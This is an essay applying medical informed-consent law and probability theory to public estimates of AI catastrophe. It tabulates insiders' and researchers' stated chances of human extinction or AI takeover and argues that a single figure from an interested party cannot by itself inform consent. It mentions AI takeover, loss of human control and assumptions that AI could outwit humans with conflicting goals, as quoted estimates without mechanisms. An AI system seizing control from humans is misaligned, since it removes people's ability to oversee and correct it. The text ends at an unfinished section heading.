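# Can a single probability from an interested party inform consent to catastrophic risk?

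## Stated extinction probabilities and what informed consent requires

P(doom) is an informal name for the probability a person assigns to a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI). "Doom" has no fixed meaning. Some speakers mean the death of every human being, and others mean a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Researchers have exchanged these figures for years, and leaders and staff at the companies that build the most capable systems now state them in public.

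Many of these figures are headline numbers, single probabilities of catastrophe given without a range, a method or conditions. Many of the people who state them are interested parties, who gain or lose depending on how others respond to the risk. The exposed people are everyone who would bear the harm, whether or not anyone asked them. For human extinction, that means everyone alive. Whether a headline number from an interested party can inform the exposed people's consent depends on what sort of probability it is and on what consent requires.

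### The numbers in circulation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon gave no percentage. The same night Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), put the probability at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes both posts. Hubinger was referring to future systems that improve themselves. He called the risk from existing models "low", according to GDN Online, and did not explain how extinction would happen. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

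The best-known figure from an executive is a year older and comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. When asked about his p(doom) at a public event in Washington in September 2025, he said he hated the term, then answered 25 per cent. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) describes the exchange, and TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* quotes his full sentence.

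Higher figures come mostly from people who have left the developers or never worked on AI for them. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a training method behind modern chatbots while at OpenAI, lectured on the subject in November 2026. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50 per cent if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds of human extinction to a coin toss in a series of video interviews with current and former laboratory staff that the non-profit Palisade Research published in 2026. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reported his estimate in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda, who still works at Google DeepMind, gave at least 10 per cent, which he called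 "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on AI alignment since long before today's systems existed. He told an interviewer, as quoted in Business Today, that humanity more likely than not has less than a decade left. IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* gives his figure alongside that of Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies the field.

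| Speaker | Words | Event | Time span | Condition | Source and date | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, executive | "25% chance that things go really, really badly" | Undefined | None | None | TechRadar, September 2025 | Co-founder and head of Anthropic, which was preparing a share sale a year later |
| Elon Musk, executive | "as high as 20%" (the reporters' wording) | Undefined p(doom) | None | None | Axios, September 2025 | Owner of the developer xAI |
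| Evan Hubinger, employee | "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None | Axios, September 2026 | Leads alignment science at Anthropic |
| Neel Nanda, employee | At least 10%, "ridiculously high" | Human extinction | None | None | The Jerusalem Post, 2026 | Research scientist at Google DeepMind |
| Paul Christiano, former employee | "something like a coin flip" | AI systems take control from humans | None for this figure | The fastest and easiest development | Christiano, November 2026 | Sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board; heads an alignment research centre |
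| Geoffrey Irving, former employee | About half, like a coin toss (paraphrase) | Human extinction | None | None | SMARTmania, 2026 | Co-founder of a non-profit for safety research |
| Geoffrey Hinton, former employee of Google | 10 to 20% (paraphrase) | Human extinction | "A few decades" | None | IBTimes UK, 2026 | Co-founder of the AI Safety Foundation |
| Nate Soares, outsider | "More than 50% that we don't have a decade" | Human extinction | Ten years | None, though he thinks it avoidable | Business Today, October 2026 | President of MIRI; co-author of a 2025 book on the danger |

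Three of the eight figures have a time span and one has a condition, but people who repeat the figures tend to omit these details. Hinton's figure covers a few decades and he calls it a gut feeling, but Axios reported it in September 2026 without mentioning either fact. Rob Wiblin, the host who introduces Christiano's lectures, puts the risk at perhaps 50 per cent "if we don't take significant additional precautions", but by the end of the same sentence he drops the condition and speaks of driving the risk "down from 50%". Christiano himself hopes that the probability is much lower, since he does not expect the world to develop AI as fast as it possibly can. His other widely quoted claim, that there is a high risk of takeover within three years, includes no percentage. A reader who combines it with the 50 per cent figure would wrongly conclude that he put the risk at 50 per cent within three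 years.

So a headline number is sometimes the work of the person who repeats it.

None of the speakers in the table is wholly disinterested, but their interests differ in kind and size. Amodei and Musk own parts of companies whose value depends on AI. Hubinger and Nanda draw salaries from such companies. SMARTmania noted that Mary Phuong, a colleague of Nanda's, told the Palisade interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her for that reason. Irving is chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that Tom Reed, a podcast host, describes as pursuing neglected lines of safety research. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) lists Christiano as a member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and an adviser to the US government's centre for AI standards. Soares has no shares in a developer, but the institute he runs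 would have little purpose if the danger were small.

Other leaders have acknowledged the danger without giving a figure. According to Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’*, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind declared in 2023 that the risk of extinction from AI ranks with pandemics and nuclear war. Sundar Pichai of Google said on a podcast in 2025 that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high" but that he was optimistic. Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed a slower pace of development in September 2026 and discussed outside evaluators, but the post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* contains no probability.

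Amodei has moved away from the single figure. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei (2026) called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, and asked for sober discussion of particular risks. In September he told CNN that he used to talk in overall probabilities because they were easy to express. He now prefers to describe two paths, a right one on which the chance of disaster is very low and a wrong one on which it could exceed 10 per cent. Hindustan Times reported his complaint that "a 10% chance" sounds like "a roll of the dice". The two-path description describes the risk better than 25 per cent did, but it gives the people exposed to that risk less to hold him to. He attached no probability to the industry's taking the right path, so nobody can work out the overall risk.

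The people who volunteer a number are also an unusual group. Palisade acknowledges that it found its interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more willing to accept, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, has a wider sample. In December 2024 it asked researchers in the field about extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and it published the results in September 2026. According to SMARTmania, the 1,489 answers had a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18 per cent, because a minority of very high answers raised the mean. Only about a tenth of the researchers it approached took part, and it is hard to know whether worried people were more likely to reply. Still, the survey makes it hard to dismiss Hubinger's 10 per cent as peculiar to one company. Irving's and Soares's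 figures are well above the typical answer.

### Frequencies and degrees of belief

A surgeon who tells a patient that 3 per cent of people die in a certain operation is reporting a frequency, such as 30 deaths in 1,000 earlier operations. If those 1,000 cases are independent, the standard error is √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 1,000), or about half a percentage point, so the long-run rate probably lies between 2 and 4 per cent. A second surgeon with the same records would arrive at the same figure. The surgeon relies on personal opinion mainly in judging that this patient resembles the earlier ones.

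No such count exists for human extinction, which has not happened. A figure for it expresses a degree of belief, meaning how confident one person is, given what they know. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in 1937, defined this idea precisely in terms of betting. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A person whose degree of belief in the event is 0.25 regards 25p as a fair price at which to buy or sell the ticket. Someone who pays 25p for a ticket on catastrophe and 80p for a ticket on no catastrophe spends £1.05, gets back exactly £1, and so loses 5p whatever happens. The fair prices of an event and its opposite must therefore add up to £1.

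Amodei's 2025 answer passes this test because alongside his 25 per cent he gave a 75 per cent chance that things go "really, really well". Taken literally, the two figures leave no probability for a mixed future, so he was probably using round numbers to convey an attitude.

Consistency is a weak requirement. A person who gives the two outcomes 10% and 90% meets it, and so does one who gives them 50% each. The betting test fails for extinction because nobody would be left to collect. People's conduct is a partial substitute. IBTimes UK reported that Soares stopped paying into his retirement account about a decade ago because he thought AI could end humanity. That is decent evidence that he means what he says, but no evidence that his figure is right. He also made the choice before any of today's systems existed.

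A forecaster of frequent events can earn trust by being well calibrated. When a good weather forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of rain, it rains about one time in ten. Forecasters of extinction cannot build such a record, because nobody would be left to check their forecasts if it happened, and survival is only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10 per cent and another at 1 per cent, and the decade passes safely. The first expert gave that outcome a probability of 0.90 and the second 0.99, so it favours the second by a factor of only 1.1. A listener who began by trusting the two equally would now give the second a 52 per cent chance of having been the better guide. If the first expert had said 50 per cent, that figure would still be only about 66 per cent.

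People can still have better or worse grounds for a degree of belief, and evidence can change it long before the event. Christiano told his audience that developments over the preceding three to six months were roughly what one might expect to see shortly before something very bad. Another expert can look at the same developments and disagree, but the dispute is then about arguments and signs, and no table of past cases will settle it.

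Much of the public alarm of September 2026 came from hearing an expression of uncertainty as a measured failure rate. Axios observed that inside a laboratory a p(doom) of 10 per cent can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology". Its reporters then imagined Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison is fair about how much risk people will tolerate, but it misleads about where the number comes from, because engineers know aircraft failure rates from millions of flights.

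### Deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they do not. Later writers on long-range policy used the term "deep uncertainty" for the extreme case, in which neither data nor an agreed model fixes the probabilities and informed people disagree widely. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation gave an influential definition along these lines in 2003, adding that the parties may also disagree about how good or bad the outcomes are.

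A new medicine in its first human trial is uncertain, but not deeply uncertain. Doctors do not know the rate of side effects, but they agree on how to find it, and their estimates will converge as patients enrol. Neither is true of the risk of catastrophe from AI, which has no past cases. Christiano said that there is no quantitative model for estimating the probability of a takeover, and no reference class, meaning a set of past cases from which to derive a probability. He added that any figure, whether 10, 50 or 90 per cent, expresses someone's subjective opinion. He said this within a few minutes of giving his own coin-flip estimate, which should be read with that caveat.

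Nearly all the figures in the table come from worried people, so it understates the range of disagreement. Analysts at RAND concluded that an AI system would need four distinct capabilities before it could threaten humanity with extinction, and that the threat would build up slowly enough for people to respond. IBTimes UK, which reports this, also lists two unproven assumptions behind some extinction scenarios: that future systems will outwit humans, and that their goals will conflict with human interests. Soares accepts both for systems built by present methods. A sceptic who doubts either assumption will reach a far lower figure, even with no mistake in the calculation.

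Deep uncertainty is no reason to think the probability small. The lack of a model counts against confidence in safety as much as against the danger, though sceptics sometimes argue as if it counted only against the danger. Strict followers of de Finetti object to the whole category of deep uncertainty. They point out that anyone who has to act will act as if some particular probability were true, so a single number always exists for practical purposes. That is a good reply when the person who holds the belief also makes the choice. With consent, however, someone else must choose, without access to the considerations behind the believer's "25 per cent".

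### What informed consent requires

Informed consent is a person's free and knowing permission for someone else to do something that may harm them. The idea comes from medicine and from research on human subjects. An American court held in 1914 that a surgeon who operates without permission commits an assault, and a Californian court introduced the phrase "informed consent" into the law in 1957. The founding document for research is the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which makes the subject's voluntary consent essential. Judges included it in their verdict on German physicians who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. The United States developed its own rules after the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left several hundred Black men with syphilis untreated from 1932 to 1972 and did not tell them their diagnosis. A national commission then wrote the Belmont Report of 1979, which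 divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp argued in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) that a person must also actively authorise the act. Most accounts now include some version of these four elements and also require that the person be competent to decide.

Whoever proposes an act has a duty to disclose its risks. For a long time doctors disclosed what other doctors customarily disclosed. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon had not told a young man that a back operation carried a risk of paralysis of about 1 per cent, and the man was left partly paralysed. A federal appeals court in Washington replaced the customary standard with a duty to disclose material information, which is information that would matter to a reasonable person deciding whether to accept a risk. Whether a risk is material depends on both its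 probability and the severity of the harm, so a small chance of a terrible injury can be material.

Disclosing a risk does not guarantee that the listener understands it. A patient may hear "3 per cent" correctly and still believe that it applies only to other people. Similarly, a member of the public may hear Hubinger's 10 per cent and mistake it for a measured rate, like that of a surgical complication.

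Consent is voluntary when nobody has coerced or manipulated the person and refusing would make a difference. A patient can leave the hospital, but declining to use any AI product doesn't reduce a person's exposure to the risk of extinction.

Finally, consent in Faden and Beauchamp's sense requires an act of authorisation. Someone who knows about a risk and stays silent has not authorised it. Neither has someone who signs a hospital form without understanding it, though the signature can meet the hospital's legal requirements. The 110 million views of Coxon's post show that a warning spread widely, but not that anyone agreed to the risk.

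Neither the developers nor any government has asked the exposed people for their consent. The nearest thing to a substitute is politics, where representatives may decide on behalf of those who elected them. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, has proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. But only a minority of the exposed people can vote in the countries where the leading developers work. Coxon's charge that the companies are "gambling with our lives" is fundamentally a complaint that they are risking other people's lives without consent.

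No one has asked the exposed people for their consent, so we can only consider what a figure such as 25 or 10 per cent would contribute if someone did. It could not make their choice voluntary or replace their authorisation, so it could contribute only to disclosure and understanding. If a 1 per cent chance of paralysis was material to one patient's decision, a 10 per cent chance of everyone's death is certainly material to theirs. Whether the figure would also help them decide is harder to say, because the surgeon could cite earlier patients as evidence and Amodei can cite only his own judgement.

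## The argument that a single number cannot inform consent

A fact can be material to a decision without being sufficient for it. The argument that a headline number is insufficient for consent has three premises.

1. Consent to a risk is valid only if the people who give it have the material information.
2. Under deep uncertainty, the material information includes the event meant, the weight of evidence (how much evidence stands behind the probability), the spread of credible estimates and the speaker's interest.
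3. A headline number from an interested party supplies none of these.
4. So a headline number from an interested party cannot by itself make consent informed.

The conclusion applies only to a number given "by itself". A listener who already knows that Amodei runs an AI company, and that other experts disagree with him, has some of the missing information from elsewhere. Premise 3 is slightly too strong, since Hubinger named both his event (AI killing all humans) and a period of ten years. But the conclusion would still follow if a speaker gave one or two of the four items and left out the rest, so the argument depends mainly on premises 1 and 2.

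### Three legal standards of disclosure

Courts have disagreed about how much doctors must tell patients. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit abandoned the professional practice standard, which requires doctors to disclose only what is customary in their profession. The surgeon had testified that it was bad practice to mention the 1 per cent risk of paralysis, because patients might turn down an operation they needed. When the young patient's mother asked whether the operation was serious, he told her it was no more serious than any other. The judges doubted that doctors had any settled custom about disclosure, and they feared that a court might mistake general silence for one. They also objected that the standard lets physicians alone decide what to reveal.

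That objection applies more strongly to AI companies, which have no settled practice of disclosing extinction risk and could create their own. If every laboratory head gave only a percentage, doing so would meet the standard.

The reasonable patient standard, the test of materiality that replaced professional custom, does not require total disclosure, which the D.C. Circuit considered unrealistic. Doctors need not mention dangers everyone knows about, such as infection, but they must disclose the alternatives to the treatment and what will probably happen without it.

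The High Court of Australia went a step further in *Rogers v Whitaker*, where a woman already blind in one eye lost the sight of the other after surgery. It held that a doctor must also disclose any risk that the doctor knows, or should know, this particular patient would care about. The UK Supreme Court adopted this test alongside the reasonable patient standard in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, and her baby had a 9 to 10 per cent chance of getting stuck at the shoulders during birth (shoulder dystocia). Her obstetrician did not mention this risk because she thought grave injury very unlikely and expected that any woman told of the danger would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with cerebral palsy. The court held that the obstetrician should have warned Montgomery, and that whether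 a risk is material "cannot be reduced to percentages". It also depends on how the harm would affect the patient's life, how much she wants the benefits, and what the alternatives are.

Nobody could apply the particular patient standard to eight billion people individually, so a public disclosure would have to contain what a reasonable person would want to know and give people a way to ask for more. Either of the patient-centred standards supports premise 1, while the professional standard would make it trivial.

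These rules about when a doctor is liable work badly as a remedy for catastrophe. A patient can win only if the undisclosed risk occurred and disclosure would have led to refusal of the treatment, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. But the courts' account of what a person needs to know before accepting a risk does apply to AI.

### How much the listener must understand

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes the usual view that a person gives informed consent only after full disclosure and with full understanding of what was disclosed. Gutmann Koch (2024) argues that American law should move closer to this ideal and make doctors responsible for ensuring that patients understand the risks, benefits and alternatives. If she is right, premise 1 is well supported and a headline number falls far short of what consent requires. But requiring full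 understanding would invalidate much of the consent that doctors and researchers now accept. In one survey of American cancer patients who had joined clinical trials, 29 per cent wrongly believed that researchers had already proved the treatment was the best for their cancer, and another 40 per cent were unsure.

Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent* (2021), cite that survey and conclude that the usual view is mistaken. They think a person needs to understand only that he is consenting, how to give or refuse consent, and what act he is permitting. He does not have to understand the risks. The separate purpose of disclosure is to stop one person from controlling another's decision by withholding facts. Whoever asks for consent must therefore disclose any fact she knows if she has reason to think it relevant and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it.

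They illustrate this with two imaginary drug trials. In both, the researcher tells a volunteer about risks A and B and warns him that there may be others, and he agrees to take the drug. In the first trial, nobody yet knows that the drug also carries risk C, and the volunteer's consent is valid. In the second, the researcher knows about C but doesn't mention it, and the volunteer's consent is invalid even though he understands just as much as in the first. Dougherty makes the same distinction in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), using the example of a radium enema. A patient who receives one in 2000 can complain that the researcher's silence about the danger invalidated his consent, but a patient who receives one in 1900, before anyone knows of the danger, cannot.

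Even on this undemanding view, a single number is a poor basis for consent. Nobody has a well-founded probability of extinction, so no developer can disclose one. But a developer does know that his figure is a personal judgement, that informed people give very different figures, and that he gains if people tolerate the risk. If he asked for consent and offered only the number, he would be like the researcher who kept quiet about C. Amodei did not do this, because he was answering a question on a stage and not asking anyone for consent. Anyone who later treated his answer as an adequate disclosure would be at fault.

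Onora O'Neill's account of consent is often counted among those that ask less of patients. In *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* (2002), she denied that consent could cover every detail of a procedure and valued it mainly as a protection against coercion and deception. But Dougherty places the book she later wrote with Neil Manson among the more demanding accounts, because it treats consent as successful communication, which requires the listener to understand what the speaker has a duty to disclose. On either reading, it is a problem if listeners mistake a number for a measured rate.

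The best defence of the single number starts from Dougherty's own view. He thinks people usually need some grasp of the risks, but can take on risks they do not fully understand if they know the risks exist and know their "rough size". A patient who cannot follow an explanation of side effects may still know that there is a large chance of minor ones. By the same reasoning, a person who knows nothing about machine learning could accept "a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies".

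I see two gaps in that defence

Dougherty's principle applies only after the person asking for consent has made reasonable efforts to disclose the facts, and someone who offers only a number has not done that. Informed people also disagree about the rough size of the risk, with estimates that range from a remote possibility to more than 50 per cent.

A modest version of premise 1 therefore holds. The person seeking consent must disclose, in terms the listener can follow, anything they know that the listener would want to consider.

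### What is material when nobody knows the odds

Doctors tend to tell patients less when they are uncertain. In *Patient Autonomy and the Challenge of Clinical Uncertainty* (2002), Parascandola, Hawkins and Danis complained that bioethicists had promoted shared decision-making without confronting clinical uncertainty. They thought that patients could cope with hearing about it and that frankness would protect trust. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in Britain, now similarly says that doctors who are uncertain about a diagnosis should explain this to the patient (quoted in Cox, 2025).

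Some evidence suggests that such information changes decisions. Vadim Shteyler, an American physician, describes a randomised trial in which women received decision aids about mammography. Only one group's version explained overdetection, the discovery of cancers that would never have caused harm. The explanation affected the women's intentions to have the scan. Overdetection is more a known drawback of screening than an unknown probability, so the trial supports premise 2 only indirectly.

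In *Probability and informed consent*, Ben-Moshe, Levinstein and Livengood come closest to defending premise 2 itself. They argue that a doctor who reports only a probability has often not done enough to secure informed consent. Suppose she tells a man that his vasectomy has a 1 per cent chance of failing. She may mean that 1 per cent of her own operations have failed, that 1 per cent of operations in the country have failed, or that she is 1 per cent confident that his operation will fail. He might well decline if he learned that other experts would say 3 per cent. They conclude that experts have some duty to warn patients when other experts are likely to give different figures, and that doctors should convey how good their evidence is, even if only in words.

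Montgomery's case shows how much depends on which event a probability describes. Besides the 9 to 10 per cent chance of shoulder dystocia, there was a chance of about 0.2 per cent of damage to the nerves of the baby's arm, and a chance below 0.1 per cent of oxygen loss leading to cerebral palsy or death. The Scottish courts concentrated on the two smaller risks and found no duty to warn, but the UK Supreme Court concentrated on the risk of dystocia and found that there was one. Even the 0.2 per cent is ambiguous. One passage of the judgment gives it as the risk in births where dystocia occurs, and a later one gives it as the baby's overall risk. For a diabetic mother going into labour, the chance is therefore 1 in 5,000 on the first reading (0.2 per cent of 10 per cent) and 1 in 500 on the second.

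The obstetrician also ignored the margin of error in her estimate. She put the baby's weight at 3.9 kilograms, just under the 4 kilograms at which she would have offered a caesarean. She knew that ultrasound estimates can be wrong by 10 per cent either way, so the weight could have been anywhere from about 3.5 to 4.3 kilograms, and the baby in fact weighed 4.25 kilograms.

The speaker's interest matters even when every figure is accurate. Ben-Moshe and colleagues imagine a kidney specialist who tells patients that open surgery for kidney stones succeeds 72 per cent of the time and a less invasive operation 83 per cent. He does not mention that open surgery succeeds more often on both small stones (92 per cent against 87) and large ones (71 against 69). Its total is lower because surgeons in the example used it almost entirely on large stones, which are harder to treat. He quotes only the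 totals because he earns more from the less invasive operation. A patient who knew this would have reason to ask for the breakdown. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, already requires researchers to tell subjects about their funding and any possible conflicts of interest.

### Three senses of "inform"

People who disagree about whether a headline number is informative may be using the word differently. In the weakest sense, a number is informative if it is evidence, meaning that hearing it should change a listener's estimate. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI poses a serious danger. She believes that an insider would say "10 per cent" with probability 0.6 if the danger were serious and 0.2 if it were not. When he says it, the odds triple, and her estimate should rise to about 14 per cent. But if he would have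 said it in either case, perhaps to impress investors, she has learned nothing about the danger.

The argument's conclusion is that a headline number is not enough for acceptance, meaning that someone who knew it and little else could not reasonably agree to the risk. The number can still inform the decision as evidence, and it can be enough for a refusal.

### Why refusal needs less than acceptance

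Chwang argues in *A Puzzle about Consent in Research and in Practice* that patients and research subjects must be told what they need to know to make the decision they face. When the decision is about risk, what they need to know depends on their acceptance threshold, the highest probability of harm they would accept for the benefits offered.

Suppose a woman's threshold for accepting a risk of human extinction is 0.1 per cent, and a developer tells her the risk is 10 per cent. That is 100 times her threshold, so she is right to refuse unless the developer's figure is more than 100 times too high. Nobody can measure how often human extinction happens, so "too high" here means higher than a well-informed, disinterested person's estimate. Someone who accepts the risk instead needs assurance that it is not much higher than the developer said.

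| Acceptance threshold | Response to a stated 10% | When the response is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Refuse | The figure is more than 100 times too high |
| 1% | Refuse | The figure is more than 10 times too high |
| 5% | Refuse | The figure is more than twice too high |
| 20% | Accept | The risk is more than twice the figure |

No probability exceeds 100 per cent, so a person who accepts a stated 10 per cent can never have a margin greater than ten.

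The woman needs to trust the developer far more to accept a risk because his estimate is low than to refuse it because his estimate is high. Suppose he says the risk is one in a million, a thousandth of her threshold for accepting. If she thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that he is wrong or dishonest and the risk is really 10 per cent, her overall probability is about 0.2 per cent. That is twice her threshold, so she should refuse. If he instead says 10 per cent and she is 98 per cent sure that he is exaggerating and there is no danger at all, her overall probability is again 0.2 per cent, and she should still refuse.

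She can also refuse even if the event is somewhat vague. Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. If she takes that figure at face value, she can refuse as long as at least one in 250 of those bad outcomes is extinction.

Refusal and acceptance differ morally as well. The D.C. Circuit observed that a patient may decide for any reason that appeals to him, so he may refuse even with little information. Someone who accepts gives up a right, and other people then act on that acceptance. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer have argued that the understanding required for valid consent should vary with the risks and benefits, according to a summary by PRIMR, an American organisation for research ethics. They would accept a less than fully autonomous decision for low-risk research. By the same reasoning, a person would need to understand a great deal to validly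 accept a risk of extinction.

The asymmetry has limits. It protects only people whose thresholds are far below the stated figure, and someone with a threshold of 5 per cent who refuses at 10 has a margin of only a factor of two. Refusal can also harm people, if it denies them cures that AI would have brought. And a speaker can manipulate people into refusing by exaggerating the danger, as well as into accepting by playing it down.

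### Patients who decide on one number

An obvious objection is that patients every day consent on the basis of a single number. A surgeon puts the risk at 3 per cent, the patient signs, and few people think the consent is inadequate.

The patient's number, however, is usually based on a good deal of evidence. Ben-Moshe and colleagues give the example of a woman in labour whose doctor puts the chance of permanent injury from an epidural at 0.0006 per cent. The figure comes from a count of 161,550 obstetric epidurals in the United Kingdom, one of which was followed by a permanent injury. Her doctor can cite the count and another doctor can check it, though she may never look it up herself. Before T. M. Cook and his colleagues did the count, anaesthetists had quoted risks of such complications ranging from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. Cook's team questioned whether patients could give genuinely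 informed consent on figures of such doubtful validity. Critics of p(doom) now make the same complaint that these specialists made when medical estimates varied a hundredfold and rested on little data.

Ben-Moshe and colleagues reply more drastically that people typically do not give informed consent, even when they seem to. That makes their position consistent, but many readers will take it as a sign that the standard is too high. The difference in evidence is a better answer, because it does not imply that most ordinary medicine lacks informed consent.

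They also concede that in unusual cases where even a competent doctor has no good estimate, admitting ignorance is probably required and perhaps sufficient. Premise 2 therefore does not demand the impossible, because a developer who cannot produce a track record for extinction forecasts can still say that none exists.

### A risk nobody can refuse alone

Another objection is that individual consent is the wrong model, because a person who refuses a global risk, unlike a patient who refuses surgery, is still exposed to it. On this view, disclosure can inform only a collective decision by voters or their representatives.

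Dougherty discusses an example adapted from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, in which officials dig up hazardous waste to move it and a pedestrian is hurt taking a short cut through the site. Whether the officials can hold the pedestrian responsible depends partly on whether they publicised the danger, since a warning would have let him choose another route. People cannot avoid a global risk by choosing another route, so even a perfect warning would not transfer responsibility to those who heard it.

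The objection is right about individual consent, but it does not show that a single number is enough. Voters and legislators need to know which event the number describes, the evidence for it, the disagreement about it and the speaker's interest, for the same reasons a patient would. They may also need a more reliable figure than a cautious individual does. Suppose each of 100 voters rejects any risk above a personal threshold, which is below 1 per cent for 40 of them, between 1 and 10 per cent for 30, and higher for the other 30. If they all believe a stated figure of 10 per cent, 70 vote against the risk and it is rejected. If they had instead been given the correct figure of 1 per cent, only 40 would have voted against the risk and it would have been accepted. The error makes no difference to how the 40 most cautious voters vote, but it changes the result for everyone.

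A vote in favour also would not amount to consent by the 40 who opposed it. The decision would bind them only if the majority had legitimate authority over them, and no electorate today includes everyone exposed. Dougherty's officials had duties besides publicity. They needed a good reason to dig up the waste and had to take reasonable steps to make the site safe.

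## What event a number refers to, and the cases it is compared with

Voters, like patients, cannot weigh a probability until they know which event it refers to. People who give a probability of AI catastrophe often leave the event vague, and they rarely name past cases that could support the figure. They could define the event in a sentence, but naming suitable cases is harder because there may not be any.

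### Extinction, loss of control and "really badly"

Nate Soares says explicitly in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he means "literally everyone on the planet dying". Paul Christiano warned in September 2026 of the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", as quoted by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. People might survive that, possibly in comfort, but they could no longer decide their own future or undo the mistake. Someone who read only Chivers's headline would probably assume that Christiano meant extinction.

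Amodei's phrase "really, really badly" covers both of these outcomes and perhaps others, such as a lasting dictatorship or a war that most people survive.

The events nest inside one another. Dead people control nothing, so extinction is also a permanent loss of control, and either would count as things going really badly. For any one person, then:

P(extinction) ≤ P(permanent loss of control) ≤ P(things go really badly)

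Amodei's 25 per cent gives a probability for only the last of these. His probability of extinction would be 5 per cent if he thinks one in five bad outcomes would kill everyone, and 0.5 per cent if he thinks one in fifty would.

"Catastrophe" can also mean something far smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Late in 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. For 18 of them, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at more than 10 per cent if people carry on as usual. A catastrophe in this study could be a million deaths, or a loss of $100 billion with no deaths. Hubinger also gives a figure of "more than 10 per cent", but for extinction, which would kill about 8,300 times as many people as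 a disaster with a million deaths.

### What listeners hear

When a speaker doesn't say what event a probability refers to, listeners decide for themselves. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) reports a 2002 survey of 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens about what such a forecast means. They could choose between rain in 30 per cent of the region, rain for 30 per cent of the time, and rain on 30 per cent of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last of these, that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten.

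About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose that reading. In the European cities only a fifth to a third did, and people there tended to pick it as the least sensible of the three. They most often chose rain for 30 per cent of the time, which implies that it will certainly rain tomorrow and only the duration is uncertain. A few people offered their own readings. One woman in Berlin thought that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black, and several people took the figure to mean that three meteorologists in ten expected rain.

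Familiarity with rain percentages helped only a little. Dutch media had used them since 1975 and Greek media did not use them, but most people in both Amsterdam and Athens missed the intended meaning. Susan Joslyn, a psychologist, described the same confusion among Americans, who mistook the chance of rain for the area it would cover or how long it would last, in the University of Washington's *People’s misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009).

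The misreadings made little difference to what people would do. On average, those who understood the forecast would take an umbrella at a 56 per cent chance of rain, those who thought it referred to duration at 54 per cent, and those who thought it referred to area at 51 per cent. More is at stake in medicine. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who warned patients that Prozac carried a 30 to 50 per cent chance of sexual problems. He meant that three to five patients in ten would have them. Many patients thought they would have problems in 30 to 50 per cent of their own sexual encounters, and they seemed calmer once he explained that the figure referred to the share of patients affected.

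Specialists in AI forecasting have made a mistake similar to the one about meteorologists. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI. The average answer was 23 per cent. According to a comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, its report first presented this figure as the probability of the scenario, and the institute corrected the wording after criticism. An expert can expect 23 per cent of the panel to choose a scenario and still be sure that most of the panel will reject it.

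Gigerenzer's team recommends naming the class of cases a probability refers to, as in "3 out of 10 times when meteorologists make this prediction". Nobody can name such a class for human extinction, but someone who gives a probability of catastrophe can still say whether they mean extinction, and by when.

### The time span

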